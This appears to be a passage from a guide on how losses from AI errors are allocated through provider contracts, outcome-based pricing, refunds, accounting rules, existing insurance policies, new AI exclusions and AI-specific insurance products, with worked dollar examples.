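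The terms for AI agents are stricter. Google makes customers "solely responsible" for anything an agent does or fails to do, and for any liability from switching off the agent's built-in requests for human confirmation. Its contract also excludes an agent's actions from the definition of output, so the copyright indemnity for output doesn't cover them. OpenAI likewise makes customers responsible for what agents do, share and buy on their behalf. If an agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50, the customer has to resolve the mistake with the shop or the bank.

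### A $2 million loss under a $120,000 cap

A liability cap limits what one party can owe the other under a contract. Anthropic caps its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and OpenAI set the same limit in its May 2025 agreement. Microsoft's standard customer agreement sets a similar cap for subscriptions, and Google's Workspace terms refer to a cap in the main customer agreement.

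Suppose a software company pays its AI provider $10,000 a month, and an error by the provider's model destroys the records of the company's customers. The company loses $2 million, made up of $800,000 in compensation to customers, $700,000 in lost profit and $500,000 to rebuild the data. The most it could recover from the provider is $120,000, which is a year's fees and 6% of the loss, so it would bear at least $1.88 million itself.

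The company would probably get less than that. Under Anthropic's terms, it would first need a legal ground for its claim, and a false output alone is not a breach because Anthropic never promised accuracy. The terms also exclude lost profits and lost data, which could remove $1.2 million of the claim. The two sides could then argue over whether the compensation to customers is a direct loss or an excluded indirect one. The company would reach the cap only after winning those arguments. The May 2025 agreement with OpenAI lifted the cap for gross negligence and willful misconduct, but an ordinary wrong answer isn't evidence of either. The company should therefore plan on recovering nothing.

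The cap depends on the price of the service, not on the possible harm. If the error happened after two months, the company would have paid only $20,000, so the cap is lowest when the company knows least about its error rate. If the provider halves its prices, the cap eventually halves too. At one cent per output, the firm in the earlier examples would pay $1,000 a year for its 100,000 outputs, so its cap would be $1,000, while its expected loss is $60,000.

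Customers can have even less protection when they try a new model early. For preview products, Google limits its liability to $25,000 or the normal cap, whichever is lower, and gives no indemnity. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI accepted no liability for beta services.

### What a deployer can bargain for

Smaller AI companies often promise less than the big providers. State of AI, an online collection of AI statistics, lists March 2025 figures from the contract-rating company TermScout and Stanford's legal technology center, CodeX. In those figures, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and 17% of contracts promised that the product would match its documentation.

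These figures don't weight companies by size, so a deployer that buys from one of the largest is more likely to get an indemnity than the 33% suggests. They are also old for this market. The same page lists Anthropic's cap as the greater of six months' fees or $100, while Anthropic's current terms set it at 12 months' fees.

A deployer that buys from a vendor usually has no contract with the provider and can't rely on the provider's indemnity unless the vendor passes it on. Some vendors don't offer their own indemnity. IPsoft, for example, excludes intellectual property claims over AI output from its coverage and tells customers to verify all outputs themselves.

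A deployer with some bargaining power could ask for:

- a fixed cap, such as $1 million, for the most likely serious losses
- a list of losses that count as direct, including refunds to customers and the cost of restoring data
- a maximum error rate on a sample of the deployer's own tasks, with a price cut or a right to leave if the vendor exceeds it
- notice before the underlying model changes, with enough time to test the new one
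- access to the vendor's logs after an error
- no duty to indemnify the vendor or provider for false outputs

Where the clause goes also matters. In the May 2025 agreement with OpenAI, a signed order form took precedence over the general terms, and most later updates to those terms didn't apply to the order form.

A firm can estimate what a clause is worth. Suppose a vendor offers to raise its liability cap from $120,000 to $1 million for an extra $10,000 a year. The higher cap adds up to $880,000 of protection, so on average it is worth buying only if the chance of a loss that uses all of it, and that the vendor would actually have to pay, is above about 1.1% a year. If the vendor has made the same promise to 200 customers and one bad update harms them all, it could owe $200 million and go bankrupt, leaving the customers without the protection they paid for.

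Most small firms accept the standard terms with a click and have nobody to bargain with. They can still choose another vendor or limit what the AI is allowed to do.

### Paying only for resolved cases

Pricing can also divide the loss. With an ordinary subscription or a fee per use, a customer pays as much for a wrong answer as for a right one. Some companies that sell customer-service agents charge only for success. Intercom launched its agent, Fin, in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved conversation. Sierra charges for outcomes agreed with the client, such as resolving a conversation or saving a subscription from cancellation, and usually charges nothing if a person has to take over.

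Suppose a vendor charges a retailer 99 cents for each chat its bot resolves, and the bot resolves 60,000 of the 100,000 chats it handles in a year. The retailer pays $59,400 and owes the vendor nothing for the 40,000 chats its staff had to finish, so the vendor bears the computing costs of those failures.

The vendor doesn't bear the cost of false answers that customers believe. If 1,200 chats, or 2% of those resolved, each contain an error that costs the retailer $20, the retailer loses $24,000. It also paid $1,188 in fees for those chats, but a full refund would cover only about 5% of the loss.

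Errors can also be counted as resolutions. Intercom has counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help, which includes customers who leave because they believe a false answer. Jake Moffatt's chat with Air Canada would probably have counted as a success, because he bought the tickets and didn't dispute anything until later. A resolution rate can therefore rise because the bot has become more accurate or just because it has become more convincing.

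This kind of pricing has the same flaw as the benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know". A bot that passes a hard question to a person earns the vendor nothing, while a guess earns 99 cents if the customer goes away. As with the benchmarks, the remedy would be to penalize wrong answers. Guessing would be unprofitable whenever the bot was less than 90% sure if the vendor had to return the fee for each false answer and pay a penalty of nine times the fee, or $8.91. If the retailer's checks caught only one in ten false answers, the penalty would have to be about $98.

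Vendors also have another reason to be careful, because a client that discovers many false answers may leave, but this works only for errors the client discovers. A retailer can improve the definition of "resolved" by excluding any case where the customer contacts it again about the same problem within 30 days, whether by chat, phone or email. It should also have its own staff grade a random sample of the "resolved" chats, because some customers whose problems weren't solved never contact it again.

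### Performance guarantees and service credits

In a performance guarantee, a vendor promises a measurable result and pays an agreed amount if the result falls short. Some vendors buy insurance to back this promise. Whether the guarantee helps with false answers depends on which result is measured.

| Arrangement | If the customer rejects a wrong answer and asks for a person | If the customer believes a wrong answer |
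|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Deployer pays the fee and the staff time | Deployer pays the fee and bears the loss |
| Fee per resolved case | Vendor gets no fee; deployer pays for staff time | Deployer pays the fee and bears the loss |
| Guaranteed resolution rate | Vendor pays if this happens too often | The case counts as a success; deployer bears the loss |
| Guaranteed accuracy | Vendor pays if graded samples contain too many errors | Vendor pays if graded samples contain too many errors |
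| Uptime credit | Vendor pays nothing | Vendor pays nothing |

An accuracy guarantee is the most useful of these, but it is hard to write because chance affects the measured error rate. Suppose a vendor guarantees an error rate of at most 2%, and experts grade 300 answers. A vendor with a true rate of exactly 2% will average six errors, but it will have seven or more about 39% of the time. If it must pay at seven errors, it will often pay because of bad luck and will raise its price to cover this. If it must pay only at 11 errors, it will pay despite keeping its promise about 4% of the time, but a vendor with a true rate of 3% will avoid paying about 70% of the time. A larger sample reduces both problems but requires more expert hours.

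Service credits are a weaker remedy. They discount future bills when a service misses a target, usually for uptime. A 10% credit on a $10,000 monthly bill is $1,000, and with an uptime target the customer gets it only for an outage. A contract could also offer credits for false answers, but the parties would have to agree on how to count those answers, which again raises the problem of sampling.

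### The Deloitte refund

A seller can also absorb part of the loss by returning some of the price, as Deloitte did with its welfare compliance report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. After the department published the report in July 2025, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed invented citations in it. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version in October disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and Deloitte gave up the last installment of its fee, reportedly about A$98,000.

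The refund was about 22% of the price. The department kept a corrected report for the remaining A$342,000 or so, but received no specific compensation for its staff's time or the embarrassment. Deloitte also had to pay for the corrections and faced worldwide publicity, which may well have cost it more than the refund. It used GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud, and neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's standard terms would have required either company to contribute.

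A refund is quick because the client doesn't have to prove that it lost money. The seller can also easily build refunds into its prices. If one report in 50 led to a refund of 22%, the refunds would cost 0.44% of revenue, or just under A$2,000 for each report at this price. A consulting firm could cover that by raising its fees by half a percent, so refunds of this size are a mild incentive to check more carefully.

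A refund normally can't exceed the price, so it may not cover a large loss. The invented references apparently didn't change the report's recommendations, so a partial refund was arguably proportionate. If a government had stopped thousands of people's benefits because of a fabricated finding, even a full refund of A$440,000 could have been far too little.

### When the accounts show the loss

The firm bears any loss it can't recover or pass on. Accounting rules usually forbid it from deducting the expected cost of next year's errors from this year's profit, even as a precaution.

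Under the American standard, ASC 450, a company records a loss before paying it if the loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. The international standard, IAS 37, requires a provision (a liability of uncertain timing or amount) when the company has an obligation from a past event, a payment is more likely than not, and the company can estimate the amount reliably.

The retailer whose chatbot told 10,000 customers over 50 days that they could get a delivery charge back might discover the mistake on December 20 and tell them it will pay. It should then record the expected $150,000 in that year's accounts, even if it sends the money in January. It can't add another $150,000 for a similar mistake it may make next year, because it doesn't owe anyone that money yet and IAS 37 specifically rules out provisions for future operating losses. The rule stops managers from hiding profit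 in good years and releasing it in bad ones, but it also lets a company rely on an error-prone model for years without showing the expected loss on its balance sheet.

Errors that have happened but gone unnoticed are a harder case. They count as past events, and a firm that grades random samples could estimate how many wrong answers it gave in December and how many will lead to claims. A firm without such records will struggle to produce an estimate that an auditor would accept.

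The two standards can also give different figures for the same facts. If a company is sure to lose a dispute and the cost is equally likely to be anything from $100,000 to $500,000, it records $100,000 under ASC 450 and $300,000 under IAS 37. If it has a 40% chance of losing a $2 million lawsuit, it normally records nothing under either standard and describes the case in the notes. Companies therefore tend to record large, unlikely losses late and all at once.

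A money-back guarantee reduces the revenue a vendor initially reports. If a vendor sells $10 million of service with a guarantee and expects to refund 2%, it must report $9.8 million in revenue and a $200,000 liability under the revenue rules (ASC 606 and IFRS 15). It records the liability before paying any refunds because it has already sold the service and taken on the duty to refund. A vendor with the same error rate and no guarantee reports the full $10 million, so the vendor that accepts more responsibility looks slightly less profitable at first.

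### Setting money aside

A company can still save for future errors without recording a provision. It keeps the money as part of its own capital and usually gets no tax deduction until it pays a loss. A large company may instead set up a captive, an insurance company it owns that mainly insures its owner.

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle potential lawsuits, because insurers were reluctant to cover the full risk. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive insurer. The biggest claims against the two companies at the time concerned copyright rather than AI errors. A fund of investors' money would protect only the provider. A deployer that lost $2 million to a false answer would have no right to it, and the cap in its contract would still limit what it could recover.

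Saving works well for frequent, small losses but badly for rare, large ones. A firm that expects a $2 million loss about once in 50 years would have to save $40,000 a year for 50 years to cover it. If the loss came within the first five years, the firm would have saved $200,000 at most.

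## Finding out what existing insurance covers

Insurance handles rare, large losses better than saving does, because an insurer can pay a $2 million claim in the first year out of premiums from many firms. Most firms already hold several liability policies. Whether any of them would cover an AI error depends on the kind of loss and, increasingly, on whether the insurer has added a clause about AI.

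### What triggers each policy

General liability insurance pays when a firm injures someone or damages their property (Coverage A in the standard American form). It also pays for certain other wrongs, such as defamation (Coverage B). The hardware chain whose chatbot gave dangerous advice about an extension cord would claim under Coverage A for the customer's burned hand and the damage to the neighbor's house. But the policy normally pays nothing to a customer who only lost money.

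Errors-and-omissions (E&O) insurance covers claims that a firm made mistakes in its professional or technical work. Lawyers buy a version called legal malpractice insurance, and software companies buy technology E&O. According to Gallagher Re (2026), technology E&O protects companies that provide technology services, so many firms that only use AI don't have it.

Cyber insurance usually applies only after a security incident or data breach, and the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a chatbot's invented answer is neither. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims against the people who run a company, such as shareholders' claims that managers misled them about the company's AI.

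| Policy | Usual trigger | Invented court citation | False chatbot promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, defamation | No | No |
| E&O | Claim over faulty professional or technical work | Through the malpractice version | Perhaps, if the firm has it and it extends to customer service |
| Legal malpractice | Client's claim over legal work | Yes, for the client's damages | No |
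| Cyber | Security incident or data breach | No | Usually no |
| D&O | Claim against managers | Only if someone sues the managers | Only if someone sues the managers |

### The fake citation and the false promise

A malpractice policy generally pays the client's damages and the cost of defending the claim. It usually doesn't pay court fines, returned fees or the firm's own time. The law firm in the earlier example could expect to recover little or none of its $58,000 loss. If the fake citation instead caused a client to lose a strong $2 million case, the policy should pay, up to its limit, unless it has an AI exclusion.

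The false promise is harder to match to a policy. The retailer whose chatbot misstated the delivery policy refunded $60 to each of 2,500 customers, or $150,000 in total. Even if the retailer has an E&O policy that applies, the insurer has to decide whether this is one claim or 2,500. With a deductible of $10,000 per claim, it would pay $140,000 for one claim and nothing for 2,500 claims of $60 each. Such disputes are likely when an AI tool repeats an error, according to a Lloyd's Market Association report described by Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan. Many policies also require the insurer's consent before the firm agrees to pay anyone, so a retailer that refunds its customers without waiting for consent could lose any cover it had.

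The same report distinguishes between a person who fails to notice a model's error, which an E&O underwriter may be willing to cover, and a fault in the firm's own systems, which the underwriter would leave to other policies. The lawyer who didn't check a citation is an example of the first, while the retailer's chatbot, which answered customers without human review, is probably an example of the second. A firm that stops checking its AI's work because the AI has improved should therefore find out whether doing so reduces its coverage.

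Jeziorski (2026), in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, writes that insurers increasingly deny technology E&O claims when a model promises refunds the firm can't support. He works for an insurance broker and names no case. Assured (2026) knew of no cyber claim that an insurer had denied because AI was involved. The statements concern different types of policy, so both could be true, but neither comes with claims data.

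### Silent cover and the NotPetya precedent

Until recently, most policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI. If such a policy covers an AI loss, insurers call the cover "silent". Ropes & Gray notes that this creates uncertainty for both sides. A firm may count on cover that the insurer later disputes, or may never claim for a loss that the insurer would have had to pay.

Insurers had the same problem with computer attacks. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and some claimed on their property insurance. The drug company Merck sought about $1.4 billion. Its insurers cited a war exclusion, but New Jersey's courts held that it didn't apply, and the parties later settled. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace for specialist insurers, told its members to state in their policies whether they covered cyber losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung,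 Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 2020 as the deadline for property reinsurance treaties.

AI is following the same path faster, but less insurance is available to replace the lost cover. Separate cyber policies were already on sale when the standard general liability form addressed cyber risk (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*), whereas policies written for AI errors are still new. AI losses are also harder to define than cyber losses. Leung and colleagues point out that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to bring it about, the product that failed or just part of the background.

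### What the new exclusions remove

Most American general liability insurers build on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered them three optional exclusions for losses "arising out of" generative AI:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, the category that includes defamation.
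- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for products and completed work.

If its policy includes CG 40 47, the hardware chain could have no cover for the fire. If the policy has CG 40 48 instead, the chain would still be covered for the fire but not for a defamation suit over something its chatbot wrote. The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

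These forms make little difference to the retailer's false promise or the law firm's fake citation, because general liability insurance wouldn't have paid for either. An exclusion that the insurer W. R. Berkley wrote for E&O, D&O and fiduciary policies matters much more. (Fiduciary policies protect people who manage employee benefit plans.) National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full text, which excludes claims arising out of "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. One clause lists promises "made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent".

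Another clause excludes claims over the firm's failure to detect content that a third party made with AI. In a malpractice policy, such a clause could leave a lawyer like Tim Murphy, the local counsel in the Oregon winery case, without cover for someone else's use of AI. Berkley also defines AI more broadly than ISO does, including any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions or recommendations. Read literally, that definition includes a bank's credit-scoring model.

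Some insurers don't exclude a loss but limit the payout with a sublimit, a lower ceiling for one type of loss within a policy. Life Insurance International, summarizing a Financial Times report, writes that a QBE cyber policy with $5 million of cover would pay only about $250,000 for "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's AI model and use it without paying. Beazley drafted a limit for AI-related regulatory breaches but said it was not yet in any active policy. The report put both insurers' limits at roughly 10% of the policy's value, though QBE's example works out to 5%.

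Neither sublimit applies to false answers. QBE says it is adding protection for new risks, and Assured agrees, because most cyber policies don't expressly mention LLMjacking. That defense is reasonable if the firm's earlier policy might not have covered the loss. For a $1 million loss, a guaranteed $250,000 is better on average than an unclear policy only if the firm had less than a 25% chance of making the insurer pay in full. Brokers told the Financial Times they feared that insurers would extend such limits to other AI losses.

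### How far "arising out of" reaches

Courts often read "arising out of" as requiring only some causal connection, which is looser than "caused by". For example, a builder might use AI to estimate the materials for a balcony. The estimate lists too few bolts, the foreman orders that number without checking, and the balcony collapses and injures people. Although a person made the last mistake, the insurer can argue that the injuries arose out of generative AI. Rosanes makes the same point about contractors who use AI for one estimate and do the rest of the job without it.

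Policyholders have good arguments against an insurer that relies on an exclusion. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* explains that courts read exclusions narrowly and have found coverage when the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. If a lawsuit contains one claim that the policy might cover, the insurer generally has to defend the whole suit. So if a customer blamed the fire on both the chatbot and a faulty heater, the insurer might have to defend the chain against both claims.

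Courts may also refuse to apply an exclusion so broadly that it removes nearly all the cover the firm paid for. This should help a software company that uses AI in everything it sells. The argument is weaker for a retailer that uses AI only in its chatbot, because its policy still covers claims unrelated to AI, such as a shopper slipping on a wet floor.

No leading court decision has settled which side is right. As of July, there was still no bellwether case on AI exclusions, according to Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), and none seems to have appeared since. Insurers could attach the ISO forms only from January, and an injury usually takes more than a few months to lead to a lawsuit and then a coverage dispute.

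### Forms filed and forms in use

An insurer normally has to file a form with a state's regulator before using it there. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from zero in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers.

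These figures count insurers' permissions to use the exclusion, not the policies that contain it. A dozen insurers that each filed for four types of policy in 49 states would produce 2,352 records, almost as many as the 2,369 in force, even if none had added the exclusion to any policy. A September headline, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), overstates its evidence, which is the same count of filings. The count can also miss exclusions, because insurers in the "surplus lines" market for unusual risks generally don't have to file their forms.

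How widely insurers use the exclusions is much less certain. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Ropes & Gray reports that several insurers have said they have no current plans to use the exclusions they filed. But the broker Gallagher says in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies. A founder of Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately, but Testudo sells AI cover and would benefit if they did.

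An exclusion added at renewal can also remove coverage for errors the firm has already made. E&O, cyber and D&O policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force. If a lawyer files a fake citation in 2026 and the client sues in 2027, coverage depends on the 2027 policy. General liability policies more often cover injuries that happen during the policy year, so an old policy without an AI exclusion may still pay for an injury from that year.

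### What insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by comparing 55 AI threats, such as hallucination and deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance items. Fourteen of the items were products or endorsements that cover AI, six were existing types of policy and six were exclusions or groups of exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged from public documents whether the item covered the threat, excluded it, left coverage unclear or did not address it. They settled disagreements by discussion.

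The researchers found no position in 969 combinations. Of the other 461, 52.7% were affirmative, 27.5% silent and 19.7% excluded. The 52.7% depends on which 26 items the researchers chose, more than half of which were AI products, so it is not a market share. Listing more exclusions would have lowered the percentage without any change in the market.

The paper sorts the threats into four tiers:

1. Insurers openly offer cover for the threat, as with hallucination and biased output.
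2. Cover is silent, as when employees use AI tools their employer hasn't approved.
3. Insurers actively exclude the threat from some policies.
4. Ordinary private insurance doesn't fit, as when one widely used model fails and thousands of firms claim at once.

Hallucination is in the first tier because eight products are sold as covering it, but Berkley's exclusion would remove it from an E&O policy. The tier therefore shows only that a firm can find such cover for sale, and the firm's existing policies may not include it.

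The study's main limit is that it measures what insurers say in public, not what they pay. The researchers count hallucination as covered if a product page names it, even though the contract may contain conditions that defeat most claims, so they call their count of affirmative cover an upper bound. No detailed loss data that could replace this count has been published for any of the AI products. A companion paper compared the threats with 3,054 reported AI incidents and found that seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although none of the incidents involved it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

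### Unmanageable risk or a separate price

Insurers may have added the exclusions because they consider the risk unmanageable. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers lack the data on the frequency and size of losses that they need to set any price. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a far-reaching technology and that claims would probably increase, according to The Decoder.

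The other explanation is that insurers want to charge a separate premium for a risk that old policies covered for free. Lam told Insurance Journal that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse a customer altogether. McMullin expects some insurers to cover AI for an additional premium, as happened with cyber risk. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reports that the cyber insurer Coalition announced endorsements in December 2026 that expand and affirm its AI cover.

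Both explanations are probably right, each about a different kind of loss. An insurer can price unrelated mistakes by individual chatbots once it has some claims experience, but a failure that hits thousands of customers at once is much harder to price. The broad wording excludes both kinds of loss. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

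A firm can ask its insurer for two quotes, one with the AI exclusion and one without it. If the insurer will remove the exclusion for, say, another $3,000 a year, that is its price for the risk. If it refuses at any price, the firm has to look for cover elsewhere or bear any losses itself.

### Questions for the broker at renewal

A general question such as "Are we covered for AI?" invites a general answer. The firm will learn more by describing the errors it fears most and asking about each policy:

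- Which policy would pay if our chatbot made the same false promise to 2,500 customers, and would we pay one deductible or 2,500?
- Would our malpractice or E&O policy pay if an employee relied on an AI error without checking it? What if no person was involved?
- Has the insurer changed any definition, exclusion or endorsement in a way that affects AI? (Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that insurers may narrow cover this way without a clause titled "AI exclusion".)
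- Has the insurer filed an AI exclusion that it hasn't yet added to our policy, and how much notice would we get?
- Will it replace "arising out of" with narrower wording, or list the AI uses it means to exclude?
- Does any sublimit apply to AI losses, and does it include legal costs?
- What have we told the insurer about our use of AI and our checks, and could it refuse to pay if that is no longer accurate?

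The firm should get the answers from the insurer in writing, because a broker's opinion usually doesn't bind the company that has to pay.

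## Buying AI-specific insurance and judging its price

A firm whose existing policies exclude AI errors can buy a policy that explicitly covers them, which insurers call affirmative cover. Small specialist agencies design most of these policies and sell them on behalf of larger insurers, which carry the risk. The limits below come from Armilla, The Royal Gazette, and Leung and colleagues, who list no limits for Testudo or HSB.

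| Product | Launched | What triggers payment | Highest published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI liability | April 2025 | A claim against the firm | $25 million per firm, $5 million per model |
| AIUC AI liability | July 2025 | A claim, if the AI has passed a certification test | $50 million |
| Testudo AI liability | January 2026 | A claim against the firm | None found |
| HSB AI liability for small businesses | March 2026 | A claim against the firm | None found |
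| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | A model misses an agreed accuracy target | €15 million, through the insurer Mosaic |

Premiums are harder to find than coverage limits. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), call the current products expensive, scarce and often narrow, but quote no prices. Leung and colleagues found no product with a published claims history, so a buyer can't check how reliably these insurers pay claims.

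### Cover for other people's claims

Armilla's policy covers claims by people who lost money because of a hallucination, an agent's wrong decision or a leak of private data. It also covers damage to their property and the cost of some regulatory investigations. Chaucer, the insurer that launched the product with Armilla, describes it as third-party liability insurance. A company like PocketOS could therefore claim on such a policy if its customers sued over lost bookings, but probably not for the cost of rebuilding its own records.

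Buyers have reason to ask, before signing, how the insurer counts models under the limit of $5 million per model. If a firm runs its chatbot, contract tool and coding agent on the same provider's model, the insurer might count them as one. The firm would then have $5 million of cover for all three combined, rather than the $15 million it may have expected.

A buyer with separate AI and cyber policies also risks each insurer saying the other should pay. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* describes a package that combines the two policies, with rules set in advance for which one pays. The package offers at least $25 million of AI cover alongside $10 million of cyber cover.

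The first exclusion to look for is one for failures of the AI provider's model. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from these failures, including hallucinations, because a single failure could affect thousands of customers. A retailer whose chatbot runs on a provider's model could then lose most of the coverage it wanted. The exclusion would also be hard to apply, because without detailed logs nobody may be able to tell whether a false answer came from the model or from the retailer's own instructions and documents.

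### Cover for a model that underperforms

Munich Re's aiSure pays when a model misses a target, whether or not anyone sues. Slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describe two uses. A vendor can guarantee its product's accuracy and insure the payments it would owe under that guarantee. A company can also insure itself against errors in AI it uses for its own work.

Munich Re gives the example of a bank that replaces its property valuers with a model. If the model overvalues a house in a way that a human valuer would not have, Munich Re covers the bank's loss. It is sensible to measure the model against human error instead of perfection, but somebody then has to establish what a human valuer would have done.

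The performance target matters more than the policy's limit. Dennis Bertram, who leads AI underwriting at Mosaic, told The Royal Gazette that the target depends on the model and on what the vendor has promised its customer. Suppose a vendor guarantees the retailer in the earlier example that 98% of its million chats a year will be correct. If the chatbot makes 5,000 small errors and gives 10,000 customers the wrong delivery policy, its error rate is 1.5%, so the guarantee pays nothing, although the delivery mistake alone costs $150,000. The Mosaic product also leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to other policies, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*.

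Munich Re says this type of insurance suits frequent, small losses. Those are the losses a deployer can most easily budget for without insurance. A vendor may benefit more, because a young company's accuracy guarantee is more convincing when a large insurer backs it.

### Cover that depends on a test

AIUC publishes a standard called AIUC-1, and insurers offer cover for AI agents that meet it. In February 2026 ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced that it was the first company with such a policy for voice agents. Its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, such as hallucination and manipulation through hidden instructions.

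ElevenLabs doesn't disclose the insurer, limit, premium or exclusions, or how many tests the agents failed. If the tests were spread evenly across categories, each category had about 417. Even if the agents had passed all 417, by the rule of three their failure rate in that category could still be up to 0.7%. The tests were simulated attacks and mishaps, not a random sample of calls, so they can reveal weaknesses but don't measure p.

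A customer that builds an agent on ElevenLabs' platform still has to get its own certificate. ElevenLabs says that such agents are already up to 75% of the way to certification and that one customer finished in four weeks. The separate test is worthwhile because the customer's own documents and instructions can introduce errors that the platform's tests would miss.

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers will keep testers honest because insurers lose money when a bad system passes. This is a good argument about the insurer that pays the claims, but a weaker one about the agency that writes the standard and arranges the policy, since such agencies usually earn commission on each sale.

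### How an insurer builds the premium

An insurer starts by dividing the expected loss by its target loss ratio, the share of premiums it plans to pay out in claims. For the firm that expects to lose $60,000 a year, a target of 60% gives a premium of $100,000. The other $40,000 covers commissions, testing, claims handling and profit.

The insurer then adds a charge for bad years. Xu and colleagues set this charge as a fraction of the average loss in the worst 5% of years. The firm in the earlier example loses about $20,000 in most years but has a 2% chance each year of a $2 million error. That error occurs in two out of five of the worst years, so losses in those years average about $820,000. If the insurer charges 5% of that average, or $41,000, the premium comes to $141,000.

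The firm can pay less by covering small losses itself. With a deductible of $100,000 per claim, the insurer would pay $1.9 million for the big error and nothing for the smaller ones. Its expected payment is $38,000 a year, which makes the premium about $63,000, or $101,000 with the charge for bad years. The firm would also bear about $22,000 a year in losses, so its total cost would be $123,000, about $18,000 less than with full cover.

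It would still pay $101,000 for cover that returns $38,000 on average. A company with $50 million in the bank should probably decline. A company with $500,000 might reasonably accept, because the $2 million error would bankrupt it.

These premiums may be more than many firms expect to pay. Trout and colleagues cite a Geneva Association survey in which more than two-thirds of business leaders were willing to pay at least 10% more for dedicated AI cover. For a firm that spends $50,000 a year on its other policies, 10% is $5,000. At a loss ratio of 60%, a $5,000 premium would cover an expected loss of only $3,000 a year.

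### Why insurers struggle to estimate p and L

Large claims are rare, so an insurer learns about them slowly. With 100 customers like the firm in the example, it would see about four $2 million claims in two years. Four claims are consistent with a true average of between one and ten every two years, so the correct premium could be anywhere from a quarter of the insurer's estimate to two and a half times that estimate.

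By then the customers would also be using different models. Trout and colleagues note that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, while the length of the tasks agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months. AIUC estimates that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, but warns that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Over the same period, the largest losses appear to have grown because companies gave AI more important work. An insurer that relied on old claims could therefore set p too high and L too low.

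Testing the customer's current system avoids some of this delay, but a test result can go out of date too. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's slides, this can happen because customers start asking different questions or because the correct answer to the same question changes, as it did when the retailer changed its delivery policy.

The third difficulty is that firms know more about their own risk than the insurer does. Suppose half the applicants have an error rate of 1% and expect to lose $30,000 a year, while the other half have a rate of 3% and expect to lose $90,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone $100,000. The careful firms find this too expensive and leave. The remaining customers cost $90,000 each, so the insurer has to raise the premium to $150,000. This process, called adverse selection, can leave careful firms without affordable cover even though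 an insurer could profitably charge them $50,000.

Nuclear insurance suggests that insurers can sometimes price a risk despite sparse data. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers with very little experience estimated that serious reactor incidents would occur about once in 400 reactor-years. Later events showed this was roughly right, whereas a government report of the time had estimated one in 20,000. But nuclear insurers inspected a few reactors that changed slowly, while an AI insurer has many more customers whose systems may change every few months.

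### Pricing from an agent's activity log

Xu and colleagues propose basing the premium on what an agent does instead of which model it uses. Software sorts the actions in the agent's log into types, such as reading, sending a message, moving money, or deleting. It scores each action on factors including how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The method estimates the expected claim from these scores, the value of the customer's data, and the policy's deductible and limit.

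The researchers tested this on 25,000 simulated tasks. A single price for everyone who used the same AI differed from the expected claim by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for prices based on the logs. Under the single price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers again calculated the losses by applying their own rules to the same logs. The $569 mostly shows that the pricing method can reproduce those rules. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels that the rules produced, which suggests the rules are sensible but doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. A more informative test used 5,000 logs from coding agents. Given one failed task and one successful task, the risk score ranked the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared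 with 50% by chance.

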